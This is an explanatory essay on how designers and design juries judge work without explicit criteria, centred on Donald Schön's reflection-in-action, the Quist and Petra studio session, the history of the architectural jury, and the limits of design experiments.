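# Design studio critique and reflection-in-action: judging work without explicit criteria

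## What are reflection-in-action, the studio crit and the jury?

Design critique is the practice of judging a design by looking at it and discussing it, usually with the designer in the room. Architects, product designers and planners depend on it because much of what they make has no test of correctness. Suppose a primary school must be built on an awkwardly sloping site. An engineer can work out whether the retaining walls will hold, and the client can count the classrooms, but nobody can calculate whether the building sits well on the hill or should step down the slope instead of cutting across it. Teachers, clients and planning officers still judge designs like this every working day.

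Donald Schön (1930–1997), an American philosopher who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the best-known account of how designers judge their work without explicit criteria while they are doing it. He called this process reflection-in-action. Design schools have built two institutions on the same kind of judgement, the crit and the jury. A crit is a conversation in which a designer shows work and one or more critics respond to it. A jury is a panel of critics who hear a presentation of finished or nearly finished work and give a verdict. People who review research or plans produced by AI now face a similar difficulty, because much of that work also has no test that settles whether it is good.

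### What Schön was arguing against

Schön came to design from outside the field. He wrote his doctoral dissertation on the pragmatist John Dewey's theory of inquiry, according to the biographical essay *Donald Schon (Schön)*, and he played clarinet and piano in jazz and chamber groups. In *From Technical Rationality to Reflection-in-Action*, the second chapter of *The Reflective Practitioner*, Schön (1983) criticized what he called technical rationality, the view that professionals solve problems by applying scientific theory and technique, choosing the best means to ends already agreed on.

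Schön acknowledged that the view fits some cases. A physician who recognises measles can look up the treatment, and a nutritionist who finds a diet short of lysine, an amino acid, can recommend a supplement. But professionals seldom start with such clearly defined problems. Planners considering a new road first face a confusing mix of geographical, financial and political issues. Once they have decided which road to build, they may be able to use technique to work out how to build it. But if the road unexpectedly destroys a neighbourhood, they must again decide what problem they are trying to solve. Schön called this kind of decision "problem setting". He argued that it cannot itself be a technical task, because a technique helps to choose means, and problem setting is partly a choice of ends.

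Schön disagreed most sharply with Herbert Simon, the economist and computer scientist, who also thought professional schools had neglected design and wanted to build a science of it. Simon's model problem was to find the cheapest diet from a list of foods with known prices and nutritional contents. The diet had to supply enough vitamins and minerals, stay under 2,000 calories a day and include rutabaga no more than once a week. A computer can solve that problem, but Schön replied that somebody first had to extract it from a messier situation. Somebody had to decide, without help from the mathematics, that the diet should be cheap and that rutabaga should be limited.

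The sociologist Nathan Glazer held that medicine and law rest on firm knowledge because their ends are clear (health, success in litigation), whereas social work, education and town planning have shifting ends and so can never become rigorous. Schön disagreed with this division because medicine has confused areas too. Kidney dialysis, for example, creates more demand than a nation is willing to pay for, and no clinical technique shows who should go without. He described every profession as having a "high, hard ground", where research-based methods work, and a "swampy lowland", where the problems that matter most to people tend to lie.

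Schön quoted sociologists and educators who came close to stating technical rationality outright, but the curriculum of professional schools is his better evidence that people believed in it. The schools taught basic science first, applied science next and practical skill last, and medical schools gave the first two years to chemistry, physiology and pathology. That order makes sense if practice is the application of theory. Schön is less convincing when he writes that formal computer models had generally failed in housing policy and criminal justice, because he reports this as a growing consensus among modellers without going through the cases. Kinsella (2007), who studies the health professions, argues that readers often overlook the critique of technical rationality although much of Schön's theory rests on it, and that the critique partly explains why the theory became so popular. This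 matters because without that critique, "reflection" is only the undisputed advice that professionals should think about their work.

### Knowing and reflecting

To explain skilled judgement in the lowland without treating it as the application of a theory, Schön began with knowing-in-action, the skill that a person shows in performance and cannot fully put into words. He gave the example of handwriting in *Reflective Conversation with Materials* (Schön and Bennett, 1996), an interview with the software designer John Bennett. Someone writing a letter attends to the sentence, not to the pressure of their fingertips on the pen. But if their hand goes numb, they can no longer write properly, so they must have been using that pressure without attending to it.

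Reflection-in-action is rethinking what one is doing while doing it, usually after a surprise, so that the thought changes the next action. For example, when the ink runs low and the pen begins to skip, a writer presses harder, tilts the nib and perhaps cuts a long sentence short. If the writer later puts the pen down, looks back over the page and decides that holding the pen too upright caused the trouble, that is reflection-on-action, for which Schön borrowed Hannah Arendt's phrase "stop and think". He also described reflection on practice, in which someone notices a habit across many pieces of work, such as becoming attached to the first idea.

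The boundary between reflecting in action and reflecting on action is blurred. A baseball pitcher who changes tactics between throws has stopped throwing, but the game is still going on, and Schön accepted that pitchers do some of each. He cared mainly about whether the thinking could still change the outcome.

Surprise doesn't always lead to reflection. Schön retold an experiment in which the psychologists Bärbel Inhelder and Annette Karmiloff-Smith asked children to balance wooden blocks on a metal bar. Some blocks were weighted at one end, and in some of those the weight was hard to see. Children of six and seven tried every block at its geometric centre, as if they held a theory that things balance in the middle. When a weighted block fell, some of them put it back at the centre more carefully, made tiny corrections and finally declared it impossible to balance. Others, mostly aged seven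 to eight, treated the same failure as a fault in their theory and began to shift the blocks off centre, starting with the visibly weighted ones and moving on, almost reluctantly, to the rest.

In design, reflection-in-action usually happens through drawing. An architect sketches a building into the contours of a site, finds that the contours work against its form, and lays a new geometry over the slope. In Schön's most famous case, a studio teacher he calls Quist and a student he calls Petra discuss her design for a school with this problem. Schön's account bears on critique because he claimed that competent practitioners in general constantly make "judgments of quality" for which they "cannot state adequate criteria". If he is right, nobody can teach design judgement by handing over a list of criteria, and students have to learn it by watching people judge and having their own work judged.

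### The studio and its crits

Design schools do this in the studio, a word that means both a room and the course that students take in it. *Studio culture* (Conti, 2026), a doctoral thesis on the history of design education, includes diary entries from studios in Italy, the United States and Sweden. At the University of Oregon in 2013, each student had a desk with a tack board, a shelf, a stool and a locker, and some slept under their desks when they worked late. In an Italian engineering programme in 2010, students raced each morning for desks near a power socket. The routine is much the same from school to school. A teacher hands out a brief, a short document that sets the type of building, the site and the required spaces. Students then work on their own designs for some weeks, and critics review the work several times along the way.

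The most frequent of these meetings is the desk crit, between one teacher and one student over unfinished work. Conti's diary describes one in Ravenna in October 2010. The instructor refused to discuss drawings on a tablet, so Conti left to print them and returned about two hours later, after everyone else had had a turn. The instructor then talked while drawing over the prints in soft dark pencil, until little of the original drawings remained. The student gets advice in a desk crit, some of it drawn, but no grade. The meeting may last only a few minutes, or half an hour in a small class.

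Many schools hold an interim review partway through a project, where students pin up unfinished work for the teacher, their classmates and perhaps a guest. The review serves as a rehearsal for the final jury and leaves students time to act on what the critics say.

*The Analytics of Power* (Webster, 2007) describes the final jury in detail, based on a year of watching juries and interviewing the people in them at a British school of about five hundred students. The critics were teachers from the school, outside academics and practising architects. Chairs were fanned out in front of the pinned-up drawings, with critics in the front row and other students behind. Each student presented their project and the critics responded. After the last student, the critics summed up the strengths and weaknesses of the whole group's work. Webster's nine juries covered sixty students, or about seven each.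 Students commonly get twenty or thirty minutes each, so seven students take a morning or an afternoon, and a large class can take days.

Whether a jury also gives a grade depends on the school. At the school Webster studied, the jury gave feedback but no grade at the end of every project, and examiners graded a portfolio of the whole year's work. Students still experienced the jury as a judgement on them, which is one of several complaints critics have made about juries since the 1980s. Elsewhere the jury is itself a means of assessment. Salama and El-Attar (2010) treat it that way in *Student Perceptions of the Architectural Design Jury*, a study of schools in Egypt and Saudi Arabia, and note that schools use "jury", "review" and "critique" interchangeably. This loose vocabulary can hide the fact that a critic who is grading has to reach a verdict, and so is less free to think aloud than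 one who is only advising.

### From closed doors to open review

The jury originally only passed judgment. Salama and El-Attar trace it to the training of artists in France and date its adoption for architecture to 1795, at the Paris school that became known as the École des Beaux-Arts. The fullest first-hand account of the mature system is *The Ecole des Beaux-Arts* (1979) by Jean Paul Carlhian, an architect who attended the École in Marseille and Paris over a decade and described its curriculum as it stood after the First World War. In his account, a project began with up to twelve hours alone in a cubicle, where the student read the brief for the first time and sketched a solution. The student kept a copy, spent about six weeks developing the design with any help available, and handed in a large finished sheet without a name on it. Three days later a jury assessed all the entries, sometimes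 as many as three hundred.

About half the projects passed, and between two and five per cent won medals or other honours. The jury could also rule a project *hors de concours*, out of the competition, if it departed too far from the first sketch or broke a rule of presentation. Nobody explained the verdicts to the students. They worked out what they could from an exhibition afterwards, where the school hung every project with the student's name and result. They also went to the lectures of the professor of theory, partly because he wrote the briefs and sat in on the juries.

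Students received criticism in the atelier, the private workshop where they prepared their projects under an established architect known as the patron. Conti quotes a former student's memory of one patron moving from table to table while the other students crowded silently behind him. The older students later explained his remarks to everyone. The École thus kept its open crit separate from its closed jury. The patron gave opinions on the work in front of everyone but did not pass or fail it there, and the jury passed or failed it without giving reasons.

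Sources disagree about when students were first admitted to the judging. Salama and El-Attar write that the École opened the process to them at the beginning of the nineteenth century, but cite no source for that date. Conti, drawing on a student's memoir and on historians of the school, finds juries still meeting behind closed doors in the second half of the century, and Carlhian, who was there, describes anonymous judging decades after that. Both accounts contradict the early date. Unless Salama and El-Attar mean something weaker, such as the public exhibition of results, their date is probably wrong for the École itself. Another proposed date, after the Second World War, fits the eyewitness accounts better, though they don't prove it.

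Open judging may have no single starting date. American schools imported the French system during the nineteenth century and employed Paris-trained professors to run it, while other models of teaching developed in Germany and Switzerland. Conti reproduces a photograph from 1928–29 in which Josef Albers, a teacher at the Bauhaus, the German design school, assesses paper-folding exercises in front of the students who made them. So at least some classrooms had open judging well before 1945. The modern jury combines what the École separated, with critics reaching their view in public, giving reasons for it, and hearing the designer defend the work.

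### A vocabulary for assessment

According to Salama and El-Attar, many scholars complain that jurors respond spontaneously and never make their criteria clear to students. Explicit criteria are standards that somebody writes down before judging the work. The École, for example, disqualified any design that was drawn at the wrong scale or larger than its site, whatever its merits. A rubric is a list of explicit criteria with levels or points for each. A rubric for the school on the slope might offer ten points each for daylight, access and fit with the land, and describe what earns a three or an eight. Holistic judgement is a single verdict on the whole work, reached without adding up scores for its parts. This verdict can differ from the rubric score, since a design may do respectably on every line of a rubric and still be a dull building.

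Reliability is the degree to which independent judges, or the same judges on another day, give the same result. If the jury at the École was reliable, a second jury would have passed mostly the same half of the projects. But two juries that each passed half the projects at random would still agree on about half of them (a quarter passed by both and a quarter failed by both), so sixty per cent agreement would be only slightly better than chance.

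Validity is how closely a verdict tracks the quality it is meant to measure. It is much harder to establish than reliability because it requires some evidence of quality apart from the verdict. For a building, that might be how well it serves its users ten years on. The École could never have checked this, since nobody built the competition projects. High reliability doesn't establish validity either, because judges can share a bias. Carlhian recalls that students preferred to lay out their sheets horizontally when they could, because a wide sheet took up more of the wall and more jurors could crowd in front of it. If that helped a project with one jury, it would probably have helped with the next, and the two juries would have agreed partly because of the shape of the paper.

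## How does a designer judge work without a checklist?

Schön's answer rests largely on someone else's record of one desk crit, a meeting of about twenty minutes between Quist and Petra. Roger Simmonds, a doctoral student at MIT, observed the studio in the mid-1970s for a study of architectural education directed by two deans, William Porter of MIT and Maurice Kilbridge of Harvard. In *Kinds of Seeing in Designing*, Schön and Wiggins (1992) credit Simmonds with the observation and with inventing the names Quist and Petra. Simmonds's thesis, *Learning to learn and design* (1978), which Schön supervised, is about students in a graduate school of architecture.

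The transcript appears in *Design as a Reflective Conversation with the Situation*, the third chapter of Schön's *The Reflective Practitioner*. It is hard to follow without the sketches, because Quist talks while he draws on tracing paper laid over Petra's drawings, and his sentences are full of "here" and "this". Schön had to work out what Quist was pointing at, and sometimes made new sketches to show it, so the published record includes a good deal of Schön's interpretation. The tracing paper also lets Quist sketch a hillside cut into terraces in a few seconds and throw the sheet away if he dislikes the result. Schön called a drawing used like this a virtual world, meaning a representation in which a designer can easily try changes and undo them.

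### A school on a difficult slope

Petra has been designing an elementary school for about a month and is stuck. She has tried to "butt" the shape of the building into the contours of the land, but the shape does not fit the slope. Some of her decisions already depend on others. She chose her spot because it relates to a field, but the approach road comes in elsewhere, so the gym had to go where she has drawn it. She has also replaced six small classrooms with three large L-shaped units, each holding two neighbouring grades.

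Quist asks Petra whether the drawing is to scale and how the layout sits relative to north and south. Then he rejects the problem as she has set it. The site is too "screwy", he tells her, so she should start by imposing her own order on it. "You should begin with a discipline, even if it is arbitrary", he says, and she can always break it open later. The discipline he means is the parallel lines that her L-shaped classrooms already suggest. Schön called this step reframing, which means replacing the first statement of a problem with a different one. Petra had been asking how to make a building follow the hill, and Quist asks instead what would happen if she laid a regular geometry across the hill and adjusted it where it fitted badly.

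A designer finds out whether a change works by drawing it and looking at the result, so Schön treated each change, which he called a move, as a small experiment. Quist's most important move sets the three classrooms into the slope, one below another. The ground falls at most 15 feet from the near end of the top classroom to the far end of the bottom one, so he divides the fall into three intervals of five feet. In Schön's reading of the sketch, the roof of each lower classroom is then five feet above the ground on the next level up, which implies a room about ten feet high with half its height below that ground. Quist remarks that five feet is the "maximum height for a kid", so he sees the spaces at the changes of level as nooks, sheltered places on a child's scale, which a much larger or smaller interval would not have given him.

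The nooks are an example of what Schön called back-talk, the unintended effects of a move from which the designer learns something new about the situation. The term is a metaphor, since what designers learn from a drawing depends on their own experience. Someone who had never watched small children play might learn nothing from the same drawing.

The gallery surprises Quist more. Petra had thought of it as a "general pass-through". Quist first suggests it could be a kind of garden, a soft area behind the hard-edged classrooms. He then extends it so that people walking along it can look down into the space below, and calls that "nice". When they take stock, he says that "in a very minor way" the gallery has become the major thing, because it doesn't repeat as the classrooms do. He compares it to a device that the Finnish architect Alvar Aalto might have invented to give a building some order.

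When they come to the administration block, Petra is glad to move it because it blocked the way to the gym. Quist objects far more strongly to where she had put it, calling it "No good, horrible" because it ruins the whole idea. That idea, the terraced classrooms with their gallery, did not exist when the session began. A little earlier, Quist had even sketched in the administration "just sort of like what you have here", without complaint. It is unclear whether he meant the same spot, because the transcript has only "here" and "there". If he did, he accepted the position before there was a gallery and rejected it afterwards because it would spoil the gallery.

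### Three ways of judging a move

To see how Quist told a good move from a bad one, it is easiest to start with Petra's own move from six classrooms to three, which Schön and Wiggins analysed almost phrase by phrase. She saw that the six units were "too small in scale to do much with", and this judgement of quality gave her a problem to solve. She drew the L shapes, looked again and judged them better. She also noticed that the layout did things she had not been trying for. It put grade one beside grade two, which she had wanted for educational reasons anyway, and it made a space that felt like a "home base". Schön and Wiggins conclude that a move succeeds when "you get what you intend, and you like what you get". They use "like" broadly, to cover whatever the designer sees could be made of the result.

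Schön and Wiggins give two reasons why Petra didn't write down all those aims at the outset and test the layout against them. First, she was not aware of them all until she had a drawing to look at. Second, even a small change to a building affects so many things that nobody could weigh them all before drawing a line. They point out that even arranging books on a shelf becomes a design problem once the owner cares about subject, size and colour together. Petra kept the problem small enough to handle by working on scale alone and letting in other considerations as she noticed them.

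In his account of Quist, Schön holds that a designer evaluates each move by whether its consequences are desirable, whether it fits the implications of earlier moves, and what new problems or potentials it creates. Terracing the classrooms has desirable consequences because it produces nooks, which Quist thinks a school for young children should have.

The implications of earlier moves work like "if ... then" statements. If the kindergarten goes over here, then the administration goes over there. Schön calls this "a literal logic of design", and it becomes stricter as the session goes on, because each choice commits the designer to others. Quist says "can" or "might" when he is trying things out, and "should" or "must" when he is following up a choice. The terraces keep to the parallel lines he started from. He also checks them against the land and finds that the whole arrangement "works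 slightly with the contours", which is a weak fit but enough for him. The administration block fails this test. The only problems the transcript records with its position are that it blocks the route to the gym and that it doesn't fit what Quist has since drawn around it.

The implications are not absolute, though. Quist keeps urging Petra to "soften" the geometry once she has established it. For example, the cafeteria could depart from its regular shape to catch the sun in both summer and winter. Schön takes this to mean that a designer may break the discipline knowingly but not by oversight.

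A move can also be good because of the work it leads to. The terraces need retaining walls, and nobody has yet considered how to treat the areas the nooks open onto. Petra will have to work out whether walls or steps should connect the levels, and where. Quist treats these as problems worth having. Petra's attempt to fit the building to the contours led to no further work, which by this measure was as serious a fault as the bad fit.

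A designer can judge the same feature differently in each respect. The gallery offers a pleasant view and gives the plan some order, but Petra, who finds it "awfully cute", worries about how people will get through the library. Schön gives no formula for weighing these respects against one another, and Quist simply decides that the gallery is worth the trouble.

### Where the norms come from

A designer needs some norm to judge a nook desirable or a classroom too small. Schön sorted the terms that Quist and Petra used into twelve groups, which he called design domains. Each domain includes names for parts of the design and norms for judging them.

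| Domain | What it covers | Example from the session |
|---|---|---|
| Program/use | What the building and its parts are for | Five feet as "maximum height for a kid" |
| Siting | Features of the land | The slope, the hill and the gully |
| Building elements | Buildings and their components | Gym, kindergarten, ramp, steps |
| Organization of space | Kinds of space and how they relate | The gallery as a "general pass-through" |
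| Form | Shape, geometry and the experience of moving through | The auditorium as a "hard-edged block" |
| Structure/technology | Methods of building | A construction module for the classrooms |
| Scale | Size in relation to other things | Classrooms "too small in scale" |
| Cost | The price of construction | None |
| Building character | The kind of building it resembles, such as a warehouse | None |
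| Precedent | Other buildings, styles and architects | Aalto |
| Representation | Drawings and models | Looking at the slope in section |
| Explanation | How the designer accounts for the design to others | An order that Petra "could explain to someone" |

Some of these norms are nearly as definite as a building regulation. One is the approximate height of a child, and another is the remark in the session that "no city will plow a road that steep". Others, such as the softness of the area behind the classrooms, have no unit of measurement. Quist moves between the two kinds without comment, often in the same sentence. So he has standards even though he has no checklist, and an observer could have written some of them down in advance.

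Quist doesn't attend to all the design domains equally. He refers to the organization of space many times, to precedent, structure and explanation once each, and never to cost. Schön took these frequencies as a guide to Quist's priorities at an early stage of design, and a teacher may well want a student to have an idea before she prices it. But terraces and retaining walls are expensive, and a school board might have objected to the first one. If a designer's norms leave out cost, a move can do well in all three of Schön's evaluations and still be unaffordable. Schön and Wiggins later listed cost and building character among the domains Quist brings in, which contradicts Schön's earlier count, but the published transcript supports that count.

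Schön and Wiggins call the domains constructs based on "slender evidence", because Petra may have considered things she never put into words and may group together matters that an analyst separates. The domains are best read as a list of the topics two people discussed in twenty minutes.

### Judging the new problem

A designer can make a string of good moves in answer to a badly chosen problem. In the fifth chapter of *The Reflective Practitioner*, Schön therefore proposes five questions for judging how a practitioner has reframed a problem. Comparing the solutions that different framings produce isn't enough, because each framing changes what counts as a good solution.

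The practitioner asks whether he can solve the new problem. Quist can solve his, at least in outline. The parallel geometry fits the slope tolerably well, although nobody yet knows the dimensions of the grid and Petra will have to "draw and draw" to find them. The practitioner also asks whether he likes what he gets by solving the problem, and Quist clearly does.

A designer also asks whether the reframing has made the situation coherent. Petra arrived with separate problems, including the slope and access to the gym. By the middle of the session, Quist can point to a single arrangement in which repeated classrooms step down the hill and a gallery connects them. Petra says it makes "much more sense" than her original shape.

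Schön then asks whether the result agrees with the practitioner's fundamental values and theories. Quist states some of his aloud, including that a designer should alternate between working from the single unit and working from the whole, and that a geometry can constrain a building too much or too little. The reframed school suits both beliefs. It also suits Petra's educational aims because it keeps her paired grades, although Quist never asks about those aims in the published transcript.

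Finally, the practitioner asks whether he has kept the inquiry moving. Petra came in unable to get beyond a diagram. She leaves with a middle area to size, several grids to try, and advice to worry about the geometry of the site before the roof.

Quist answers two of these questions, about liking and about values, from his own preferences. A critic with different preferences could ask the same five questions about the same drawing and reject it. An architect who thought a building should disturb the land as little as possible might see the terraces as a failure, even if they solved Quist's problem neatly. People disagree about how rigorous such a test can be.

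### The appreciative system

Schön calls these preferences an appreciative system, a term he took from Geoffrey Vickers, an English lawyer and administrator who wrote about judgement in public policy. Practitioners use this set of values and preferences to judge whether a result is good or bad. Schön (1992) explains in *Designing as reflective conversation with the materials of a design situation* that an appreciative system may belong to one person, a group or a whole culture. Without one, Petra could not have found fault with her six classrooms or known that three were better.

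Schön and Wiggins cite the architect Christopher Alexander's point that people can recognise a bad fit without knowing the rule it breaks. Alexander's example was the Slovakian peasants who made admired shawls for generations. He argued that they needed only the ability to see when a shawl was bad and avoid repeating the mistake, not a special gift for inventing beautiful ones.

Petra says much the same near the end of the session, when she remarks that "intuitively you look at the shape and you know it's wrong", but that it is very hard to get down to the reason. Quist replies that this is what she is there for, and goes back to the geometry of the site. Schön writes that Quist has been able to give Petra reasons for her intuitions, which seems generous. Quist has given her a principle about working between part and whole, and a persuasive demonstration, but his explanation of what was wrong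 with her shape hardly goes further than calling the site screwy.

Appreciative systems differ from one designer to another. In a course at MIT, Schön and his colleague Jeanne Bamberger asked four students to make something they liked from each of three construction kits: Lego, Tinkertoys and an engineering kit called Modula. Schön (1993), in *Learning to Design and Designing to Learn*, reports that each student saw the materials differently. Two never used Modula's tubes, a third used them as rigid beams, and only the fourth, Rex, made use of their flexibility. Two students refused to use the hammer, one because it seemed like cheating and the other out of dislike for permanent connections. Schön also says that he and Bamberger could tell who had built what without being told. This is only suggestive, because he gives no count of right and wrong guesses and the builders were their own students.

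Rex's structure is more useful evidence, because it shows how a personal preference can set a problem whose solution anyone can check. Rex had built a three-dimensional cross of bricks around a cube and wanted to connect its six ends. None of the rigid pieces was the right size, and neither were the tubes until Rex found a way to join short ones to long ones. Other people didn't have to like the cross to see whether its ends were connected. Petra's judgement that her classrooms were too small also set a problem of this kind. Another architect might have been content with the classrooms, but once Petra had decided they were too small, the L shapes she drew could still have failed to solve that problem.

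Sharing a judgement may be harder than two people expect. In an exercise that Schön adapted from the architect John Habraken, one player built a Lego structure according to a rule and another tried to continue it, and neither could speak. In one round, Fred, a computer scientist, was trying to get odd angles. Turid, an architect, noticed wheels that turned and had nothing built on them, so she added more wheels. In another round, an architect thought of the rule the computer scientist intended but dismissed it as absurd. It helps that Quist and Petra are in the same field and can talk, but Petra still has to work out what her teacher sees in the drawing from a few pencil strokes and the word "nice".

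Appreciative systems also change over time. Schön and Wiggins suppose that Petra had at some point learned to judge units like her six classrooms too small, and they consider acquiring such preferences a large part of becoming an architect.

### Seeing a new site as an old one

Quist dismisses the slope as a source of order almost as soon as he looks at it. Schön attributes this speed to Quist's repertoire, the stock of past cases, images and solutions a practitioner can draw on. He compares Quist to a chess master who has a feeling for certain positions on the board and doesn't need to play out every line.

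According to Schön's fifth chapter, an experienced designer sees a new site as an old one before being able to say how the two are alike and how they differ. A physician who recognises measles can look up the treatment, but the designer has no category to put the site in. Instead, the resemblance suggests something to try. If it works, the designer may be able to say afterwards what the two sites had in common.

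Schön illustrated this kind of seeing with a puzzle from the psychologist Max Wertheimer, who asked people to find the area of a parallelogram. Some noticed that they could cut a triangle off one end and fit it into the gap at the other. They could then see the figure as a rectangle and multiply base by height, which they already knew how to do. Others saw this only after working on the problem, or never did. The formula is easy to state, but Schön argues that people must first see the figure this way to understand the formula well enough to apply it to parallelograms lying at any angle.

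On this view, designers learn cases first and derive rules from them. Schön compared them to lawyers who disagree about which principle should decide a case and go back to precedents to settle it. Quist could perhaps derive a rule from the slopes he has known, such as "impose a geometry where the contours offer none". But to use that rule, Petra would still have to recognise when a site's contours offered no geometry, which is what she had failed to do here.

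The session only weakly supports this part of the theory. Quist mentions Aalto but no earlier school or hillside project of his own, and Schön says only that Quist has "perhaps" tried many approaches to sites like this. Schön also concedes that Quist's fluency may hide the process he wants to illustrate, since Quist never visibly makes and corrects a mistake. *It's complicated* (2022), a paper on Schön's debt to Dewey, separates reflection-in-action from reflection on one's own reflection-in-action, a distinction that Schön's wording tends to blur. It fits Quist, who constantly rethinks the school but, by Schön's account, reflects very little on how he does so, and a student could easily miss the process. Malinin, in *Situated Design-Thinking in Architectural Practice*, compares Schön's concepts with research on the mind and brain, and argues that Schön never gave architects' knowledge the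 credibility he had promised.

### Standards that appear during the work

The case for standards that develop with the design is stronger, because the transcript shows them developing. When Quist calls the placing of the administration horrible, he is applying a clear standard, that nothing should spoil the gallery and the space around it. Petra could have written that standard down then, but nobody could have put it in the brief at the start of the semester, when there was no gallery worth protecting. Her home base is similar. She hadn't aimed for it, but Schön and Wiggins suggest that once she had noticed it, she might hesitate to make any move that threatened it.

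Schön warned against reading the end of such a process back into its beginning, a mistake he called historical revisionism. Quist was still deciding what to look for while he drew, though someone who saw the finished school might suppose he had been looking for a building with terraces, nooks and a gallery from the start. Schön's objection to the diet problem therefore also applies to Simon's description of designing as a search within a space of possible solutions.

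A more systematic study of a different designer found the same pattern. In *Unexpected discoveries and S-invention of design requirements*, Suwa, Gero and Purcell (2000) analysed a design session by a practising architect. They examined whether unexpected discoveries, in which the architect noticed a feature of a sketch that he or she had not intended when drawing it, went together with the invention of new design requirements. The two went together in about half of the whole process. A discovery prompted a new requirement, and a new requirement tended to lead the architect to another discovery. One session by one architect can't show how common this is, and the proportion might be quite different for a hospital with a long brief than for a house. But Suwa and colleagues studied a practitioner at work rather than a teacher giving a demonstration, so Quist's wish to impress a student can't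 explain their result.

Philosophers disagree about whether standards of this sort count as criteria. In practice, what a checklist can catch depends largely on when someone writes it. A reviewer who had only the brief and a knowledge of schools could have checked the height of the nooks against a child's height and noticed that the administration block stood in the way of the gym. But that reviewer would have had no reason to object to what Quist thought was the worst thing about the block's position.

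## When is this kind of judgement rigorous, and when does it only confirm itself?

If designers discover their standards while they draw, they could in principle keep finding new ones until the drawing meets them. Schön tried to address this danger in the fifth chapter of *The Reflective Practitioner*. He compared a designer's moves with a controlled experiment, in which researchers keep their distance from what they study, change one factor at a time and try to rule out rival explanations. Designers do hardly any of this. Quist rearranged the slope, the classrooms and the gallery more or less together, and he wanted the result to turn out well.

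### Making the hypothesis come true

Schön used "experiment" for any action someone takes to see what it leads to. A painter who puts two colours side by side to see how they look is exploring, and the experiment succeeds if the painter discovers something. A chess player who advances a pawn to protect the queen is testing a move, and what matters is whether the player likes the new position as a whole. A scientist who sets two explanations against each other is testing a hypothesis. In a laboratory these are usually separate tasks, but Schön argued that a single action by a designer can do all three. When Quist drew the classrooms stepping down the hill, he was exploring what he could do with the slope, trying to produce a layout he liked and testing his hunch that parallel lines would suit the ground.

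Quist could also act to make his hunch come true. He could dig into the hill, shift a classroom or soften a corner until the geometry fitted, and this wasn't cheating, because he wanted a school that fitted the hill. A botanist who wants to know whether a plant flowers in March, by contrast, would spoil the test by heating the greenhouse. Schön described the designer's hypothesis as something like a command, "let it be the case that X", which the designer then tries to carry out.

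Schön described the designer as playing "a game with the situation", trying to make it fit a hypothesis but staying open to finding that it won't. For him, this process isn't circular because the attempt can fail. In a self-fulfilling prophecy, by contrast, people's own behaviour keeps them from meeting evidence against what they believe. Rigour therefore depends partly on what the designer is willing to notice. For example, two architects could draw the same lines across the same hill, and one might notice a bad fit that the other ignores.

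Schön's own example of a practitioner who fails this test is a town planner in a later chapter. The planner, reviewing a private developer's plans, sees himself as an intermediary who must win concessions while appearing neutral. He keeps his opinions to himself and steers the conversation. He thinks hard throughout, but only about tactics. Because he never says what he supposes the developer wants, the developer can't correct him. Schön called this way of working a "self-reinforcing system". Reflection alone doesn't prevent it, since the planner reflects a great deal.

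### Four outcomes of a move

Schön sorted the outcomes of a move by whether the consequences surprised the designer and whether the designer liked them overall, including any unintended ones. In the table, "theory" means only the designer's belief that the move will have a particular effect. The light well and car park examples don't come from Schön.

| Consequences | Result as a whole | Theory | Move | Example |
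|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising | Undesirable | Refuted | Rejected | Petra expects her building to fit into the contours, and it doesn't |
| Surprising | Desirable or neutral | Refuted | Kept | A light well fails to brighten a corridor, but people on two floors can now see each other |
| Expected | Desirable or neutral | Confirmed | Kept | Quist expects the classrooms to step down the slope in parallel, and they do |
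| Expected | Undesirable | Confirmed | Rejected | A car park beside the entrance shortens the walk, as planned, but fills the view from the door |

Failures like Petra's with the contours prompt the most reflection. The designer identifies the belief behind the move, criticises it, replaces it and tries a new move based on the new belief. The sequence ends when a move works. A designer can make a mistake like the car park even when they know where the cars will go, because people can predict a result correctly and still need to see it before they know how much they dislike it.

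The light well is a more awkward case. The designer wrongly believed that a well of that width would light the corridor. A laboratory researcher who got that result would go back to the theory. But the designer likes the feature she ended up with, and nothing in Schön's scheme requires her to work out why she misjudged the daylight. If she doesn't, she will take the same false belief to her next building, where a dark corridor may have no view to make up for it. Designers are probably most likely to keep a bad theory when it has just led to a good result, because they have no practical reason to examine it.

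Schön's table also does not distinguish between two kinds of surprise. The "home base" in Petra's L-shaped layout surprised her but did not prove any of her beliefs wrong, whereas the designer of the light well made a false prediction. Quist's gallery is like Petra's home base, since he got more from it than he had planned. The session therefore shows how Quist uses an unplanned benefit, but not what he does when one of his beliefs turns out to be false and he likes the result anyway.

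### Why a designer stops early

Schön said that a designer follows a "logic of affirmation". The designer affirms a move by finding that they like the result. Confirming a theory usually takes much more work, because a researcher has to show that its prediction held in a case where a rival theory would have failed.

In *Educating the Reflective Practitioner* (1987), Schön described building a wooden gate that wobbled as he nailed it together. He knew that a diagonal piece would make it rigid, but he had to get the corners square first. He remembered that a square has equal diagonals. After some frustrating attempts to measure them with a yardstick, he hammered a nail into each corner, measured from nail to nail with string and adjusted the frame until the two lengths matched. Then he nailed on the diagonal piece. If the gate stays rigid, Schön can affirm his move. The triangle made by the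 diagonal may be what stiffens the gate, or the extra nails may help, but he can hang the gate without finding out, whereas someone writing a manual on gates would need to know.

Schön accepted that other theories might explain why one move failed and the next succeeded. He argued that a practitioner compares rival explanations only until a move is affirmed or leads to a new understanding of the situation. Practitioners want to understand a situation mainly so that they can change it. Unlike researchers, they also need hypotheses they can turn into moves. A true account of why the slope is awkward helps Quist only if it suggests something to draw.

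This is reasonable for someone who only wants a school, but it is riskier for a teacher. Petra left the session with a layout and a theory that she should begin with a geometric discipline on a difficult site. The layout may have worked for another reason. Each classroom now sits at its own level, and a curved row that followed the contours might have fitted just as well if Quist had stepped its floors in the same way. Quist never drew that version because he already had an arrangement he liked, so Petra can't tell whether the parallel lines or the change in levels solved her problem.

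### What a drawing can test

Quist worked on tracing paper rather than on the site itself. The drawing is a virtual world that gives a designer some of the control a laboratory provides. The pencil lines stay put, so the designer can slow down and examine them, and no machinery breakdowns interrupt the work. A designer can also separate things that always come together in a building, for example by settling the shape of a classroom before choosing its materials.

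A drawing has these advantages because it leaves so much out. Schön lists soil, wind, the cost of materials and labour, and the qualities of surfaces among the omissions. The section through Quist's terraces would look the same on dry gravel or waterlogged clay, though on clay the half-buried classrooms might need expensive drainage. Designers can also leave out things that a drawing could show, such as the length of a wheelchair ramp. At the slope of one in twelve that American accessibility standards allow, a ramp needs sixty feet of length for every five-foot change in level, not counting landings.

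Schön concluded that experiments in a virtual world are reliable only to the extent that their results transfer to the built world. Architects learn how well they transfer by moving between drawings and finished buildings, and they have to remember what a drawing leaves out when they interpret it. The design researcher Visser characterises design as the construction of representations. That describes Quist's twenty minutes well, but children would have to use the building rather than the drawings.

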